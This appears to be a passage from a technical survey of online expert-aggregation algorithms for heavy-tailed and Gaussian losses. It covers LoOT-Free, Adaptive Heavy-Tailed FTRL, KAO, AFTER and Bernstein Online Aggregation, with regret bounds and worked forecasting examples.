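Under the condition of Moulin and colleagues, an opponent can choose a new loss distribution in every round after seeing all earlier rounds. The comparator is the expert with the smallest *expected* total loss, which is easier to match than the best expert in hindsight.

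The central example is a variable that equals √n with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero. Its expected square is 1 for every n. Among n independent copies, at least one is non-zero with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is at least 63%. The expected value of the largest copy is therefore at least 0.63√n.

Let n = NT, the number of losses that N experts have in T rounds. Suppose each loss is a mean between 0 and 1 plus such a variable with a random sign. The expected squared loss is then at most 4, but the expected largest loss is of order √(NT). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the rare loss is about 3,160 and the largest loss averages about 2,000. The term that is supposed to dominate the regret bound, √(θT ln N), is only 526. A longer sequence does not help, because both terms grow like √T. The problem is worst for large pools of experts. With ten experts, the largest loss averages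 about 200 and the main term is 303. Moulin and colleagues show that the Fréchet distribution, which is common in economics, produces similarly large maxima.

A sharper proof would not remove the older algorithms' dependence on the largest loss. They keep their learning rate η below one over that loss, and Moulin and colleagues sketch why this leads to large regret. Suppose one expert always loses 0 and the others lose 1 plus the rare large amount. In the example with a thousand experts, one rare loss of 3,160 forces η down to about 0.0003. If no other large loss occurs, the best expert's weight grows by a factor of only 24 relative to each of the others over all 10,000 rounds, and it ends with about 2% of the total weight. Unless η is too small to be useful, the regret of such an algorithm is at least 0.29/η, and so at least 0.29 times the largest loss.

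The problem is worse for squared error, because it squares the rare value. If the outcome contains a jump of ±√T with probability 1/T, its expected square stays bounded, but the largest squared error is of order T. Exp-concavity gives a regret bound of 2 ln N times the largest squared error, so this bound grows linearly with the number of rounds.

### A learning rate for each expert, and discarded losses

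Moulin and colleagues call their algorithms LoOT-Free, short for "lower-order term free". The version based on online mirror descent, LoOT-Free OMD, starts from equal weights and does the following after each round.

1. It computes the round's regret against every expert, r_{t,i}, which is the learner's average loss minus expert i's loss.
2. It adds r_{t,i}² to a running total V_i for each expert. It also adds the weighted average of these squares to a common total V̄, the sum of variances that appears in AdaHedge's bound.
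3. It gives each expert its own learning rate, η_i = √(ln(NT)) / √max(V̄, V_i).
4. If |r_{t,i}| is larger than 1/η_i, it replaces r_{t,i} with zero in this update.
5. It multiplies each weight by exp(η_i (r_{t,i} − c)) and raises any weight below 1/(NT) to that level. The constant c makes the weights add up to one. With different rates no formula gives c, so the algorithm finds it by a numerical search.

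Suppose there are ten experts and 1,000 rounds, so √(ln(NT)) = 3.03, and every running total is 400. Every learning rate is then 0.152. An expert with 1% of the weight has a loss of 100, while the others have zero loss. The learner's average loss is 1, so its regret is −99 against that expert and 1 against the others. That expert's total jumps to 10,201 and its rate falls to 0.030. Since 99 exceeds 1/0.030 = 33, the algorithm discards the loss, and the expert's weight hardly changes. The common total rises to 499, so the other rates fall only to 0.136. Under a single rate capped at one over the largest loss, all ten rates would have fallen to 0.01 or less.

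Discarding is cheap because a regret larger than 1/η_i satisfies

|r_{t,i}| < η_i r_{t,i}².

The usual regret proof already includes a term of the form η_i r_{t,i}² for each loss that isn't ignored. Since η_i shrinks as V_i grows, these terms sum to at most 2√(ln(NT)) √V_i over all rounds, so ignoring the extreme losses changes only the constants.

The resulting bound holds for every sequence of losses:

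regret against expert i ≤ 11√(ln(NT)) (√V̄ + √V_i).

A huge loss counts in full only if the comparator incurs it. If another expert incurs it, it enters V̄ in proportion to that expert's weight. This is consistent with the earlier example in which no algorithm could avoid a regret close to the largest loss, because the regret against the comparator was that large there.

Taking expectations removes most of the remaining risk. The expected values of √V̄ and √V_i are at most √(θT) and 2√(θT). In the rare-loss example, the comparator has a rare loss with probability only about 1/N, while the probability that at least one expert has one is at least 63%.

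### The guarantees and the experiments

Moulin and colleagues have a second version, LoOT-Free FTRL, which recomputes the weights from all past losses instead of updating the latest weights. It needs no minimum weight and no knowledge of T, and its bound has ln N in place of ln(NT). Up to constant factors, the guarantees are:

| Algorithm | Expected squared loss at most θ | The same, and one expert better by Δ on average |
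|---|---|---|
| LoOT-Free FTRL | √(θT ln N) | √(θT ln N) |
| LoOT-Free OMD | √(θT ln(NT)) | θ ln(NT)/Δ |
| AdaHedge | √(θT ln N) + largest loss range | θ ln N/Δ + largest loss range |

The last column applies when the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ in each round. Let S be the total weight that the learner puts on the other experts over all rounds. The learner's regret is at least ΔS. The squared regrets V̄ and V_i have expected values of at most 4θS, so the regret is also at most of order √(θS ln(NT)). Both bounds can hold only if S is at most of order θ ln(NT)/Δ², which gives the bound in the table. The theorem also covers data that violate the condition by a total amount C. Such violations add a term of order √(Cθ ln(NT)/Δ) to the regret bound.

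The constants are large. For LoOT-Free OMD, the proof gives a regret bound of 3,600 θ ln(NT)/Δ. Suppose nine experts have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1.5σ and the tenth has standard deviation σ. Then θ = 15.2σ⁴ and Δ = 1.25σ². The bound is smaller than the regret from never following the best expert only after about 550,000 rounds.

The logarithmic regret for squared error mentioned in the first section, with forecasts between −Y and Y and an expected squared outcome of at most M², comes from the same algorithm. With m_i for expert i's forecast and m̄ for the learner's, Moulin and colleagues run LoOT-Free OMD on the replacement losses

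m_i(m̄ − y) + ½(m_i − y)².

For any expert j, the learner's squared error minus expert j's is at most the regret in replacement losses, reduced by

½(m_j − m̄)² + ⅛ Σ_i p_i (m_i − m̄)².

This reduction comes from the curvature of squared error. The experts' replacement losses differ only as far as their forecasts differ, so the spread of forecasts that makes their squared regrets large also makes the reduction large. If D is the sum of the spreads over all rounds, the regret is at most of order √((Y² + M²) D ln(NT)) minus D/8. For any D, this is at most of order (Y² + M²) ln(NT).

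Clipping the forecasts to the interval [−Y, Y] can now increase the loss, because an outcome outside the interval may be closer to the original forecast than to the clipped one.

The condition on the outcome can hold even for a series that drifts without limit, because adding the same number to every forecast and to the outcome changes none of the regrets in the algorithm. We can therefore measure forecasts and outcomes from the outcome's conditional mean, its expected value given the past. Y is then the largest distance of a forecast from that mean, and M² is the noise variance. The learner does not have to know either of them. For forecasts within 5 °C of the conditional mean, a noise standard deviation of 1.5 °C, ten experts and 1,000 days, the constants in the proof make the bound about 3 million °C². The bound stays above the total noise, which grows by 2.25 °C² per day, until about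 2.5 million days have passed.

In their experiments, Moulin and colleagues used N = 15 to 135 experts and T = 20N rounds (300 to 2,700). The best expert's loss averaged 0 and the others' averaged 1. In each round, every expert also had a 1/T chance of an extra loss or gain of √(NT), which ranges from 67 in the smallest setting to 604 in the largest. These shocks are N times as frequent as in the theoretical example, so the expected squared loss is about N instead of constant.

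The three competitors were AdaHedge, Squint, which also adapts to squared regrets, and a version of exponential weights. Squint and exponential weights received the largest loss in advance, but all three competitors still did considerably worse than the LoOT-Free algorithms. When the shocks were only ±2, the algorithms performed similarly, except Squint, which was clearly worse. Its regret bound contains a term that is already about 71 in the smallest setting.

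### When even the expected squared loss is infinite

Some losses have no finite second moment. Shibukawa and Ito prove that when θ bounds only the (1+ε)-th moment, E|l_{t,i}|^(1+ε) given the past, the best possible regret, up to a constant that depends on ε, is

(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)).

For ε = 1 this is √(θT ln N). For ε = ½ it grows like T^(2/3), and for ε = ¼ like T^(4/5).

The lower bound uses one expert that never has a loss. Each of the others loses B = (θ/Δ)^(1/ε) with a small probability q = Δ/B and otherwise nothing, which gives an average loss of Δ and a moment of exactly θ. The learner can rule out an expert only after that expert has a loss, so it needs about (ln N)/q rounds to rule out nearly all the bad experts. Until then it loses about Δ per round, or B ln N in total. With ε = 1, θ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, a bad expert loses 10 about once in 100 rounds, and if there are a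 thousand experts, about one bad expert still has had no loss after 691 rounds. Choosing the worst Δ for a given T gives the rate above.

The LoOT-Free algorithms don't reach this rate when ε is below 1, because a discarded loss still enters the running totals that set the learning rates. Shibukawa and Ito construct an example. In the first half of the sequence, nothing happens except a rare shock, in which one random expert loses B and another gains B. In the second half, the best expert loses 0 and the others lose a small constant amount. The algorithm discards both parts of the shock, so its weights stay equal. But V̄ rises by 2B²/N, which lowers every expert's learning rate, so the algorithm takes a long time to find the best expert in the second half.

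For ε = ½, θ = 1, 512 experts and 10,000 rounds, the shock is about 11,800. After one such shock, LoOT-Free FTRL has a learning rate of 0.0034. If the other experts lose 1 per round, it needs about 1,800 rounds of the second half to give the best expert half the weight. With 16 experts, it needs about 670. In general, the regret exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of at least N^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))), ignoring logarithms. This factor is 2.8 for 512 experts and ε = ½, and 1 for ε = 1.

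If ε is known, the learner can repair the algorithm by adding up |r_{t,i}|^(1+ε) instead of squares and taking the corresponding root. The main algorithm of Shibukawa and Ito, Adaptive Heavy-Tailed FTRL, doesn't need to know ε, θ or T. It keeps a running scale s that plays the role of 1/η, and a regret of size r raises the scale in proportion to

min(r²/s, |r|).

Regrets smaller than s raise the scale much as they would in a root of summed squares. A regret larger than s counts in proportion to its size rather than its square. In the example with 512 experts, the shock raises the common scale to 6.4, which is 2B/N divided by 1 + ln N, so the learning rate is 0.16 instead of 0.0034. The rule works for every ε at once because min(r²/s, |r|) is at most |r|^(1+ε)/s^ε for each ε.

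This algorithm achieves the best possible worst-case rate, but on some data with a constant gap Δ its regret grows like T^(1−ε), or like ln T for ε = 1. A mirror-descent version has regret of order (θ/Δ)^(1/ε) ln(NT) on such data. If ε and θ are both known, ordinary exponential weights with a suitable decreasing learning rate, and with extreme losses discarded, achieves the best rates both in the worst case and on data with a constant gap.

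Shibukawa and Ito also give a simple method for losses that are independent and identically distributed over time. It divides each expert's past losses into blocks, averages each block and follows the expert whose median block average is lowest. An extreme loss then affects only one block's average.

Their experiments use 10,000 rounds, 16 to 512 experts and 100 repetitions. In the rare-shock case with ε = ½, the regret of the LoOT-Free algorithms rose with the number of experts, while the new algorithms had lower regret and showed no comparable rise. In another test, the shocks continued throughout and the gap between the best expert and the rest was always 1. For ε = ½, the new algorithms again did better, except with 16 experts and except for the mirror-descent version that requires a guess of T. For ε = 1, the regret of both groups grew at a similar pace with the number of experts.

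### Gaussian errors and occasional outliers

For Gaussian errors, the largest loss is much smaller than a second-moment condition permits. With ten experts and a million rounds, the largest squared error is typically 29σ², while the condition with θ = 3σ⁴ allows rare losses of about 5,500σ². Removing the largest-loss term therefore gains little, and the new methods' larger constants outweigh that gain.

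The table compares the bounds of AdaHedge and LoOT-Free FTRL for ten independent experts, in units of σ². Both bounds hold for every sequence. The figures use the average squared regrets that result when the weights stay nearly equal. The last two rows add one fault, in which an expert with 1% of the weight sends a forecast of 20 °C in Fahrenheit and the learner reads it as 68 °C. With σ = 1.5 °C, the squared error is about 1,000σ².

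| Data | Method | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian errors | AdaHedge | 209 | 4,200 |
| Gaussian errors | LoOT-Free FTRL | 750 | 23,600 |
| One faulty forecast | AdaHedge | 5,500 | 9,300 |
| One faulty forecast | LoOT-Free FTRL | 1,700 | 23,700 |

After 1,000 rounds, the fault makes AdaHedge's bound more than three times that of LoOT-Free FTRL, although both exceed the best expert's total loss of about 1,000σ². After a million rounds, AdaHedge has the smaller bound again, because the size of a single outlier does not grow with T. The fault affects the squared-error method with a running bound most, raising its guarantee from 354σ² to about 23,000σ² over 1,000 rounds.

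The learner can often catch such a fault before it does any damage, because it sees the forecasts before the outcome and can notice one that is 48 °C away from all the others. It cannot catch a faulty outcome in advance, but the damage is smaller. If the thermometer reads 48 °C too high, every expert has a huge loss, and only the differences between their losses matter. For forecasts 2 °C apart, the squared errors differ by about 190 °C², or 85σ².

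Discarding losses matters most when outliers keep getting larger as data accumulate. Errors from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, have a finite variance but much heavier tails than Gaussian errors. One expert's largest squared error is typically about 70 times the variance in 1,000 rounds and 7,200 times in a million, compared with 11.5 and 24.6 times for Gaussian errors. The largest loss grows like T^(2/3), faster than the √T term in AdaHedge's bound. The squared error has no finite second moment, so the guarantees of Moulin and colleagues do not apply. But it has a finite (1+ε)-th moment for every ε below ½, and the regret bound of Shibukawa and Ito grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

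## Measuring regret in expected loss given the past

The second-moment guarantees assume little about the noise, but their constants are very large. For ten experts within 5 °C of the outcome's conditional mean, noise of 1.5 °C and 1,000 days, the bound for squared error was about 3 million °C². A learner that knows the 5 °C and 1.5 °C values, and knows that the noise is Gaussian, can reduce the bound to about 125 °C². This smaller bound applies to the expected loss given the past, called the conditional risk, instead of the loss that occurs.

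### The noise is the same for every forecast

Let μ be the expected value of the outcome y given everything observed before the round, and v its variance given the same information. The conditional risk of a forecast x is

E[(x − y)² | past] = (x − μ)² + v.

The noise affects the risk only through v, which is the same for every expert and so cancels from the regret. The function exp(−η × risk) is the bell curve from the squared-error proof, centred on μ instead of y and multiplied by the constant e^(−ηv), which doesn't change where the curve is concave. If every forecast stays within D of μ, the risk is therefore exp-concave for η = 1/(2D²), however far the outcomes fall from μ.

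Suppose μ is 18 °C, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and experts A and B forecast 19 °C and 21 °C. Their conditional risks are 3.25 °C² and 11.25 °C². If a learner ran exponential weights on the risks, the proof for bounded squared error would apply unchanged, and the learner's total risk would exceed the best expert's by at most 2D² ln N. For D = 5 °C and ten experts, that is 115 °C².

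But the learner observes losses, not risks. In the example, B's loss minus A's is 80 − 4y, which has mean 8 and standard deviation 6. B has the lower loss when the outcome is above 20 °C, which happens on about one day in eleven. Some methods compute the risks from a model of each expert, and others estimate them from the losses and allow for the noise.

### Weights from a filter's own predicted risk

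Kalman Recursions Aggregated Online, or KAO, takes the risks from the experts' models. Each expert is a Kalman filter that assumes

y_t = X_t′θ_t + noise,  θ_t = Kθ_{t−1} + z_t,

where X_t is a vector of inputs, θ_t a vector of hidden coefficients, and z_t a Gaussian disturbance. The filter forecasts with its current estimate of θ_t and corrects the estimate after each outcome. It also keeps a matrix P_t, the covariance of its own estimation error. If the model is correct and the noise has variance σ², the filter's conditional risk is

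σ² + X_t′P_tX_t.

KAO multiplies the filter's weight by exp(−η × this number) in every round. With η = 1/(2D²), Adjakossa and colleagues obtain the bound 2D² ln N.

The recursion for P_t contains the inputs but not the outcomes, so a filter's predicted risk doesn't respond to the filter's forecast errors. Suppose two filters predict risks of 1 and 2 °C² every day and η = 0.1. After 30 days the first has 95% of the weight, even if the second has made better forecasts throughout. The proof requires each predicted risk to equal the true risk, up to a constant common to all filters. If predicted risks can be off by 0.5 °C² in either direction, the bound grows by up to 1 °C² per day.

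Taken literally, the assumption makes the regret zero, because filters whose Gaussian models are all correct for the same past forecast the same conditional mean of the outcome. The theorem is more useful as an idealisation, giving the regret of a learner who knows every expert's risk.

In practice, Adjakossa and colleagues estimate each σ² from a filter's errors over an initial period, and these estimates indicate which filters forecast badly. Their simulation used French data on temperature, cloud cover and power generation from 2013 to 2017. They generated an artificial consumption series from squared temperature and cubed gas production, and gave the learner one filter that used those two inputs and 27 that used others. KAO's mean squared error was 66.507, compared with 66.503 for the best filter and 253.06 for the standard methods in the R package opera. Part of KAO's advantage over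 the opera methods may come from tuning, because they chose its learning rate from a grid by its error on the same data. KAO also had the lowest error across 100 simulated data sets.

For experts of unknown origin, such as a commercial forecast, the method puts a filter around each one. The filter's inputs are a constant, the expert's forecast and the expert's previous error, and its coefficients follow random walks. The filter's output is a corrected forecast with a predicted risk attached. Adjakossa and colleagues did this for ten black-box forecasts of daily French electricity consumption, fitting the variances on the first half of the data and testing on the second. For confidentiality they report only ratios to the root mean squared error of the best fixed weighted average:

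| Method | Weights from linearised losses | Weights from the losses |
|---|---|---|
| KAO | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| MLpoly | 1.06 | 1.16 |

MLpoly is another rule with a learning rate for each expert. The plain average scored 1.11 and the best single expert 1.15. Linearised losses replace each expert's loss with the slope of the learner's loss times the expert's forecast, which makes the learner compete with the best weighted average. With linearised losses, KAO's lead is about 1%. The lead is larger in the last column, where KAO did better than the plain average and MLpoly did worse than the plain average.

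For the linearised version, Adjakossa and colleagues prove regret of at most G√(2T ln N) against the best weighted average, where G bounds the linearised risks. This bound can be useless for drifting series. When the coefficients follow random walks, G grows in proportion to T, so the bound grows like T^(3/2).

### Exponential weights on the observed losses

A learner without a model for each expert can run ordinary exponential weights on the observed squared errors, with a slightly smaller learning rate. Write ε = y − μ for the noise and x̄ for the learner's forecast. Expert i's loss minus the learner's is

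(x_i − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)² − 2ε(x_i − x̄).

The proof has to average exp(−η × this difference) over the noise. If ε is Gaussian with variance at most σ², the last term contributes a factor of at most exp(2η²σ²(x_i − x̄)²). This uses up some of the curvature, and what is left is enough when η ≤ 1/(2(D² + σ²)). The learner's expected total loss then exceeds that of any expert by at most

2(D² + σ²) ln N.

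For D = 5 °C, σ = 1.5 °C and ten experts, the bound is 125 °C², only 10 °C² more than for a learner that observes the risks. It doesn't grow with T, and it holds even if μ drifts without limit. This is a case of stochastic mixability, which replaces mixability when outcomes are random.

Yuhong Yang's AFTER (aggregated forecast through exponential reweighting) method comes from the same setting but uses a higher learning rate. For Gaussian errors, it weights the experts as the Bayesian mixture does, using each expert's mean and estimated standard deviation, and forecasts the weighted average of the means. Yang (2004) proves in *Combining Forecasting Procedures* that the combination's risk is at most a constant multiple of the best expert's risk plus a penalty.

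The constant factor makes this weaker than a regret bound. When all the experts use the true σ, a result of this form follows from the ln N bound for log loss. An expert's expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by (x_i − μ)²/(2σ²), and the mixture's total excess is at most the best expert's plus ln N. The squared distance of the mixture's mean from μ is at most 2(σ² + D²) times the mixture's excess. Summing over the rounds gives, on average,

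Σ(x̄ − μ)² ≤ (1 + D²/σ²) Σ(x_i − μ)² + 2(σ² + D²) ln N.

With D = 5 °C and σ = 1.5 °C, the factor is 12. This is harmless if the best expert's forecasts converge to μ, because the sum it multiplies then grows slowly. If the best expert stays 1 °C away from μ, the bound allows the combination to be 11 °C² worse than that expert every day. The Bayesian weights are equivalent to using a learning rate of 1/(2σ²) on squared errors, and lowering the rate to 1/(2(D² + σ²)) removes the factor.

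Yang also considers a learner that seeks the best linear combination of the forecasts. Estimating its weights adds variance, and indiscriminate combining can make the forecasts much worse. Yang therefore proposes an automated method that balances the possible gain from combining against the added variance.

### Experts that may stray from the conditional mean

Bounding the forecasts' distance from μ by D is hard to justify when the forecasts depend on Gaussian data. An autoregression that forecasts 0.8 times yesterday's value can be any distance from μ, because yesterday's value is unbounded. Giraud, Roueff and Sanchez-Perez (2015), in *Aggregation of Predictors for Nonstationary Sub-Linear Processes*, drop D and instead make assumptions about how outcomes and forecasts depend on the past.

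Their outcomes satisfy |y_t| ≤ Σ_j A_t(j) Z_{t−j}, where the Z are non-negative noise terms and the coefficients in each round add up to at most A*. This covers autoregressions whose coefficients change over time. The experts must satisfy what the paper calls a Lipschitz condition,

|x_t| ≤ L_1|y_{t−1}| + L_2|y_{t−2}| + …,

with the same constants for all of them and a finite sum L*. Every error is then at most a weighted sum of noise terms, with weights that add up to at most c = (1 + L*)A*.

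The learner uses ordinary exponential weights. In a round where no error exceeds 1/√(2η), its loss is at most the mix loss, as usual. In any other round, the excess is at most e², where e is the largest possible error. Since e is then larger than 1/√(2η), e² is at most (2η)^(p/2−1) e^p for any p > 2. If the noise terms have p-th moments of at most m_p, the expected regret is therefore at most

(ln N)/η + T(2η)^(p/2−1) c^p m_p.

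A smaller η makes bad rounds rarer but raises the first term. Giraud and colleagues choose η to balance the two, which gives the following rates for the total regret, up to constants:

| Assumption on the noise | Comparator | Learning rate | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite fourth moment | best weighted average | √(ln N / T) | √(T ln N) |
| finite p-th moment, p > 2 | best single expert | (ln N / T)^(2/p) | T^(2/p) (ln N)^(1−2/p) |
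| finite exponential moment | best single expert | 1/(ln(T/ln N))² | ln N (ln(T/ln N))² |

The first row uses linearised losses. In the second row, p = 3 gives T^(2/3) and p = 8 gives T^(1/4). For p up to 4, this is the rate that Shibukawa and Ito proved is the best possible for general losses with a bounded moment of order p/2. For larger p, the curvature of squared error allows a better rate. Heavier-tailed noise requires a smaller η, because past losses are then weaker evidence of which expert is best.

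Gaussian noise has exponential moments, so the last row applies, but the constants can be large. For example, if each value in a series is 0.8 times the last plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and there are ten autoregressive experts with L* = 0.8, then A* = 5 and c² = 81. The best choice of the remaining constant gives a bound of about 7,400σ² for 1,000 rounds and 22,400σ² for a million. The total noise, which grows by σ² per round, exceeds the bound after about 12,000 rounds.

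The squared logarithm arises because the condition also allows noise with tails much heavier than Gaussian. Suppose every expert's errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ. With η = 1/(2D²) and D² = 2σ² ln(NT), the same split into good and bad rounds gives an expected regret of about 4σ² ln(NT) ln N, with a single logarithm of T. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this comes to 88σ².

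Giraud and colleagues use their bounds to tune an online forecaster for an autoregression with changing coefficients. The right step size depends on how smoothly the coefficients change, which is not known in advance. They treat copies of the forecaster with different step sizes as experts, and prove that the combination reaches the best possible rate of error without needing the smoothness as an input.

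The Lipschitz condition suits this use better than it suits combining outside forecasts. It requires each expert to be a function of the past series, and a numerical weather model is not. A forecaster that always adds 1 °C to yesterday's temperature also fails the condition, because its forecast doesn't shrink to zero when the past values do.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

Regret can vary widely between sequences even when its expected value is 125 °C². *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (Wintenberger, 2014) discusses Audibert's result that exponential weights reach the fast rate on average but not with high probability. The average can be small because the combination beats every expert on some sequences, which offsets regret of order √T on others.

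Bernstein Online Aggregation, or BOA, corrects this with a second-order term in the weights. Let d_{t,i} be expert i's loss minus the learner's average loss. The update is

p_{t+1,i} ∝ p_{t,i} exp(−η d_{t,i}(1 + η d_{t,i})).

BOA gives less weight than exponential weights does to experts whose losses differ a lot from the learner's, in either direction. Suppose expert A has 90% of the weight, B has 10%, and η = 0.1. If B's loss is 4 and A's is 0, A's weight relative to B's rises by a factor of 1.49 under exponential weights and 1.70 under BOA. If A's loss is 4 and B's is 0, B's weight relative to A's rises by a factor of 1.49 under exponential weights but only 1.31 under BOA.

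The extra term matches the price of going from losses to risks. For any x ≥ −½, x − x² is at most ln(1 + x). If x is a random variable with mean zero, exp(x − x²) therefore has an expected value of at most 1. Applied to the gap between risk and loss in each round, this implies that the total gap exceeds its own sum of squares by more than ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ. When η|d_{t,i}| stays below ½, the regret in conditional risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

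2η Σ_t d_{t,i}² + (ln N + ln(1/δ))/η.

For a curved loss, the regret limits the sum of squares, which gives a fast rate. Wintenberger proves this for independent and identically distributed data and bounded losses.

Later work removes both restrictions. Wintenberger (2024), in *Stochastic online convex optimization. Application to probabilistic time series forecasting*, assumes *stochastic exp-concavity*: for some α > 0 and all allowed forecasts x and z,

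L(x) − L(z) ≤ L′(x)(x − z) − (α/2) E[(l′(x)(x − z))² | past],

where l is the loss, L its conditional risk, and a prime marks the derivative. The last term pays for the sum of squares in the bound above.

For a Gaussian forecast with known σ, log loss is (x − y)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The curvature of its risk supplies (x − z)²/(2σ²), and the expected squared slope is (σ² + (x − μ)²)/σ⁴ when the noise has variance σ². The condition therefore holds with

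α = σ²/(σ² + D²).

In units of squared error this becomes 1/(2(σ² + D²)), the learning rate that exponential weights needed for Gaussian noise.

The theory also requires the slopes of the losses to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A Gaussian slope meets this condition if its expected square is bounded. For squared error the slope is twice the error, so Gaussian outcomes meet the condition if their variance is bounded and the forecasts stay within D of μ.

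The log loss itself is exp-concave with constant σ²/D² when the outcomes lie in the same interval of length D as the forecasts. For Gaussian outcomes, the noise adds to the expected squared slope, which lowers the constant to σ²/(σ² + D²). The two values are close when D is much larger than σ. For example, they are 0.090 and 0.083 for D = 5 °C and σ = 1.5 °C. When D is smaller than σ, σ²/D² exceeds 1, but Wintenberger proves that α cannot exceed 1 when the Gaussian model is correct.

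Stochastic exp-concavity can hold even for the absolute error, which is piecewise linear with slope −1 or 1. With Gaussian noise, the second derivative of the expected absolute error at a forecast x is twice the outcome's density at x, so the expected error is curved near the mean μ. The condition holds with α = 0.48/σ if forecasts stay within σ of μ, but only with α = 0.009/σ if they may be up to 3σ away.

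Wintenberger illustrates the effect with the quantile loss, an absolute error that penalizes over- and under-prediction differently. The task was to forecast the 5% and 95% quantiles of weekly electricity load by combining three models with two unrealistic constant forecasts, zero and 1.5 times the maximum load. BOA produced sensible intervals, but exponential weights did not. Wintenberger compared the intervals by eye, which does not show that BOA's were well calibrated.

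The main result for experts concerns a scale-free BOA, in which each expert has its own learning rate, 1/√(2.2 Σ d_{t,i}²). It needs no knowledge of D, σ or α. With high probability its regret in conditional risk is of order

(N²/α)(ln ln T)².

This bound grows more slowly in T than any of the bounds of Giraud and colleagues, but it depends on N² instead of ln N. With ten experts and α = 0.083, the factor in front of the squared logarithm is about 4,400 in log-loss units, while the noise adds only about half a unit per round, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee over a few thousand rounds.

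In simulations the method did much better than that. Wintenberger had 100 experts forecast a series of zeros for 1,000 rounds. When the experts were unbiased with noise of standard deviation 1, the total squared error of the original BOA was 41% higher than that of the scale-free version. When one expert was biased by −√t and the other 99 by +√t, the original's error was almost twice that of the scale-free version. Squint, which was given the largest deviation in advance, did as well as scale-free BOA in both cases.

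With biased experts, scale-free BOA's error was 16% lower than Squint's when the noise had standard deviation 10, but 24% higher when it had standard deviation 0.1, because the scale-free rates become unstable when the first losses barely differ. Wintenberger also notes that the original BOA's method for estimating a separate loss range for each expert was flawed, and replaces it with a single doubling guess.

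### Learning a variance as well as a mean

Log loss is difficult for a learner that adjusts a reported variance because it is not always convex in that variance. With reported variance s² and error e, the loss is ½(ln s² + e²/s²) plus a constant. This is convex only for s² ≤ 2e², a condition that fails on days when the error is small relative to s. The conditional risk, which is the expected loss given the past, replaces e² with the true variance v, so it is convex for s² ≤ 2v.

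Wintenberger uses this approach to fit Gaussian forecasts of a time series. The mean is a linear function of the last p values, and the variance is a constant plus a linear function of the last q squared values, all clipped to a known range. The online Newton step, a gradient method that rescales each step using past gradients, updates the coefficients. With high probability, its regret against the best fixed coefficients is of order (p + q) ln T.

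The theorem needs the true variance to stay between cσ²/2 and σ² for some c between 1 and 2. The standard deviation on the most volatile day can therefore be at most 1.41 times that on the calmest day, which is too narrow a range for financial returns. BOA then combines forecasters with different orders p and q, but the guarantee covers only orders up to √(ln T)/ln ln T, which is order 1 for any T from 10 to about 10³².

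The experiment went beyond what the theorem covers. It combined five models with variance orders from 1 to 5 and one with constant variance to produce 90% prediction intervals for the S&P 500 index during 2020. The constant-variance forecast could not follow the March crash, and BOA ended with 1% of the weight on it. Wintenberger judged that combining the other models improved their calibration.

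To allow a wider range of variances, Wintenberger proposes mixing Gaussian forecasters that each cover a different range, with weights from the online Newton step. The regret against the best fixed mixture is again of order ln T if E[1/f_i(y)² | past] is bounded for every expert's density f_i. When the outcomes are Gaussian, this expectation is infinite unless the expert's variance is more than twice the true one, so the assumption fails for an expert that reports the correct variance. A Bayesian mixture of the same forecasters stays within ln N of the best forecaster without this assumption.

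### What the guarantees leave out

A bound on the regret in conditional risk does not bound the regret in losses that occur. Against expert i, the two differ by

2 Σ_t ε_t (x̄_t − x_{t,i}).

If the learner's and the expert's forecasts differ by 1 °C each day and σ = 1.5 °C, this sum has a standard deviation of 95 °C² after 1,000 days and 3,000 °C² after a million. The bound 2D² ln N stays at 115 °C².

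The difference averages to zero for an expert fixed in advance, but not for the best expert in hindsight, because that expert was partly lucky. Suppose two experts always forecast 1 °C above and 1 °C below the conditional mean. They have the same risk every day, yet after 1,000 days the total loss of the better one is on average 76 °C² below its total risk. Regret includes this luck in an individual-sequence guarantee but not in a guarantee in conditional risk.

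The distance D also depends on what the experts know. The learner sees the forecasts before the outcome, so μ is the mean given those forecasts as well. Suppose temperatures vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a good weather model leaves an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The conditional mean then follows the model's forecast, and an expert that always gives the seasonal average misses it by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 4.9 °C. Gaussian amounts are unbounded, so no fixed D bounds that expert's distance from μ. Adding one well-informed expert can therefore break the assumption for the others, although their forecasts haven't changed.

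These guarantees do not cover faulty outcomes. The previous section's thermometer error of 48 °C is 32 standard deviations for σ = 1.5 °C, which the Gaussian model treats as practically impossible. With η = 1/(2(D² + σ²)) and D = 5 °C, if two experts' forecasts are 2 °C apart, such an error multiplies the warmer expert's weight relative to the cooler one's by 33. If the cooler expert's loss is really lower by 3 °C² a day, it needs about two months to regain its relative weight.
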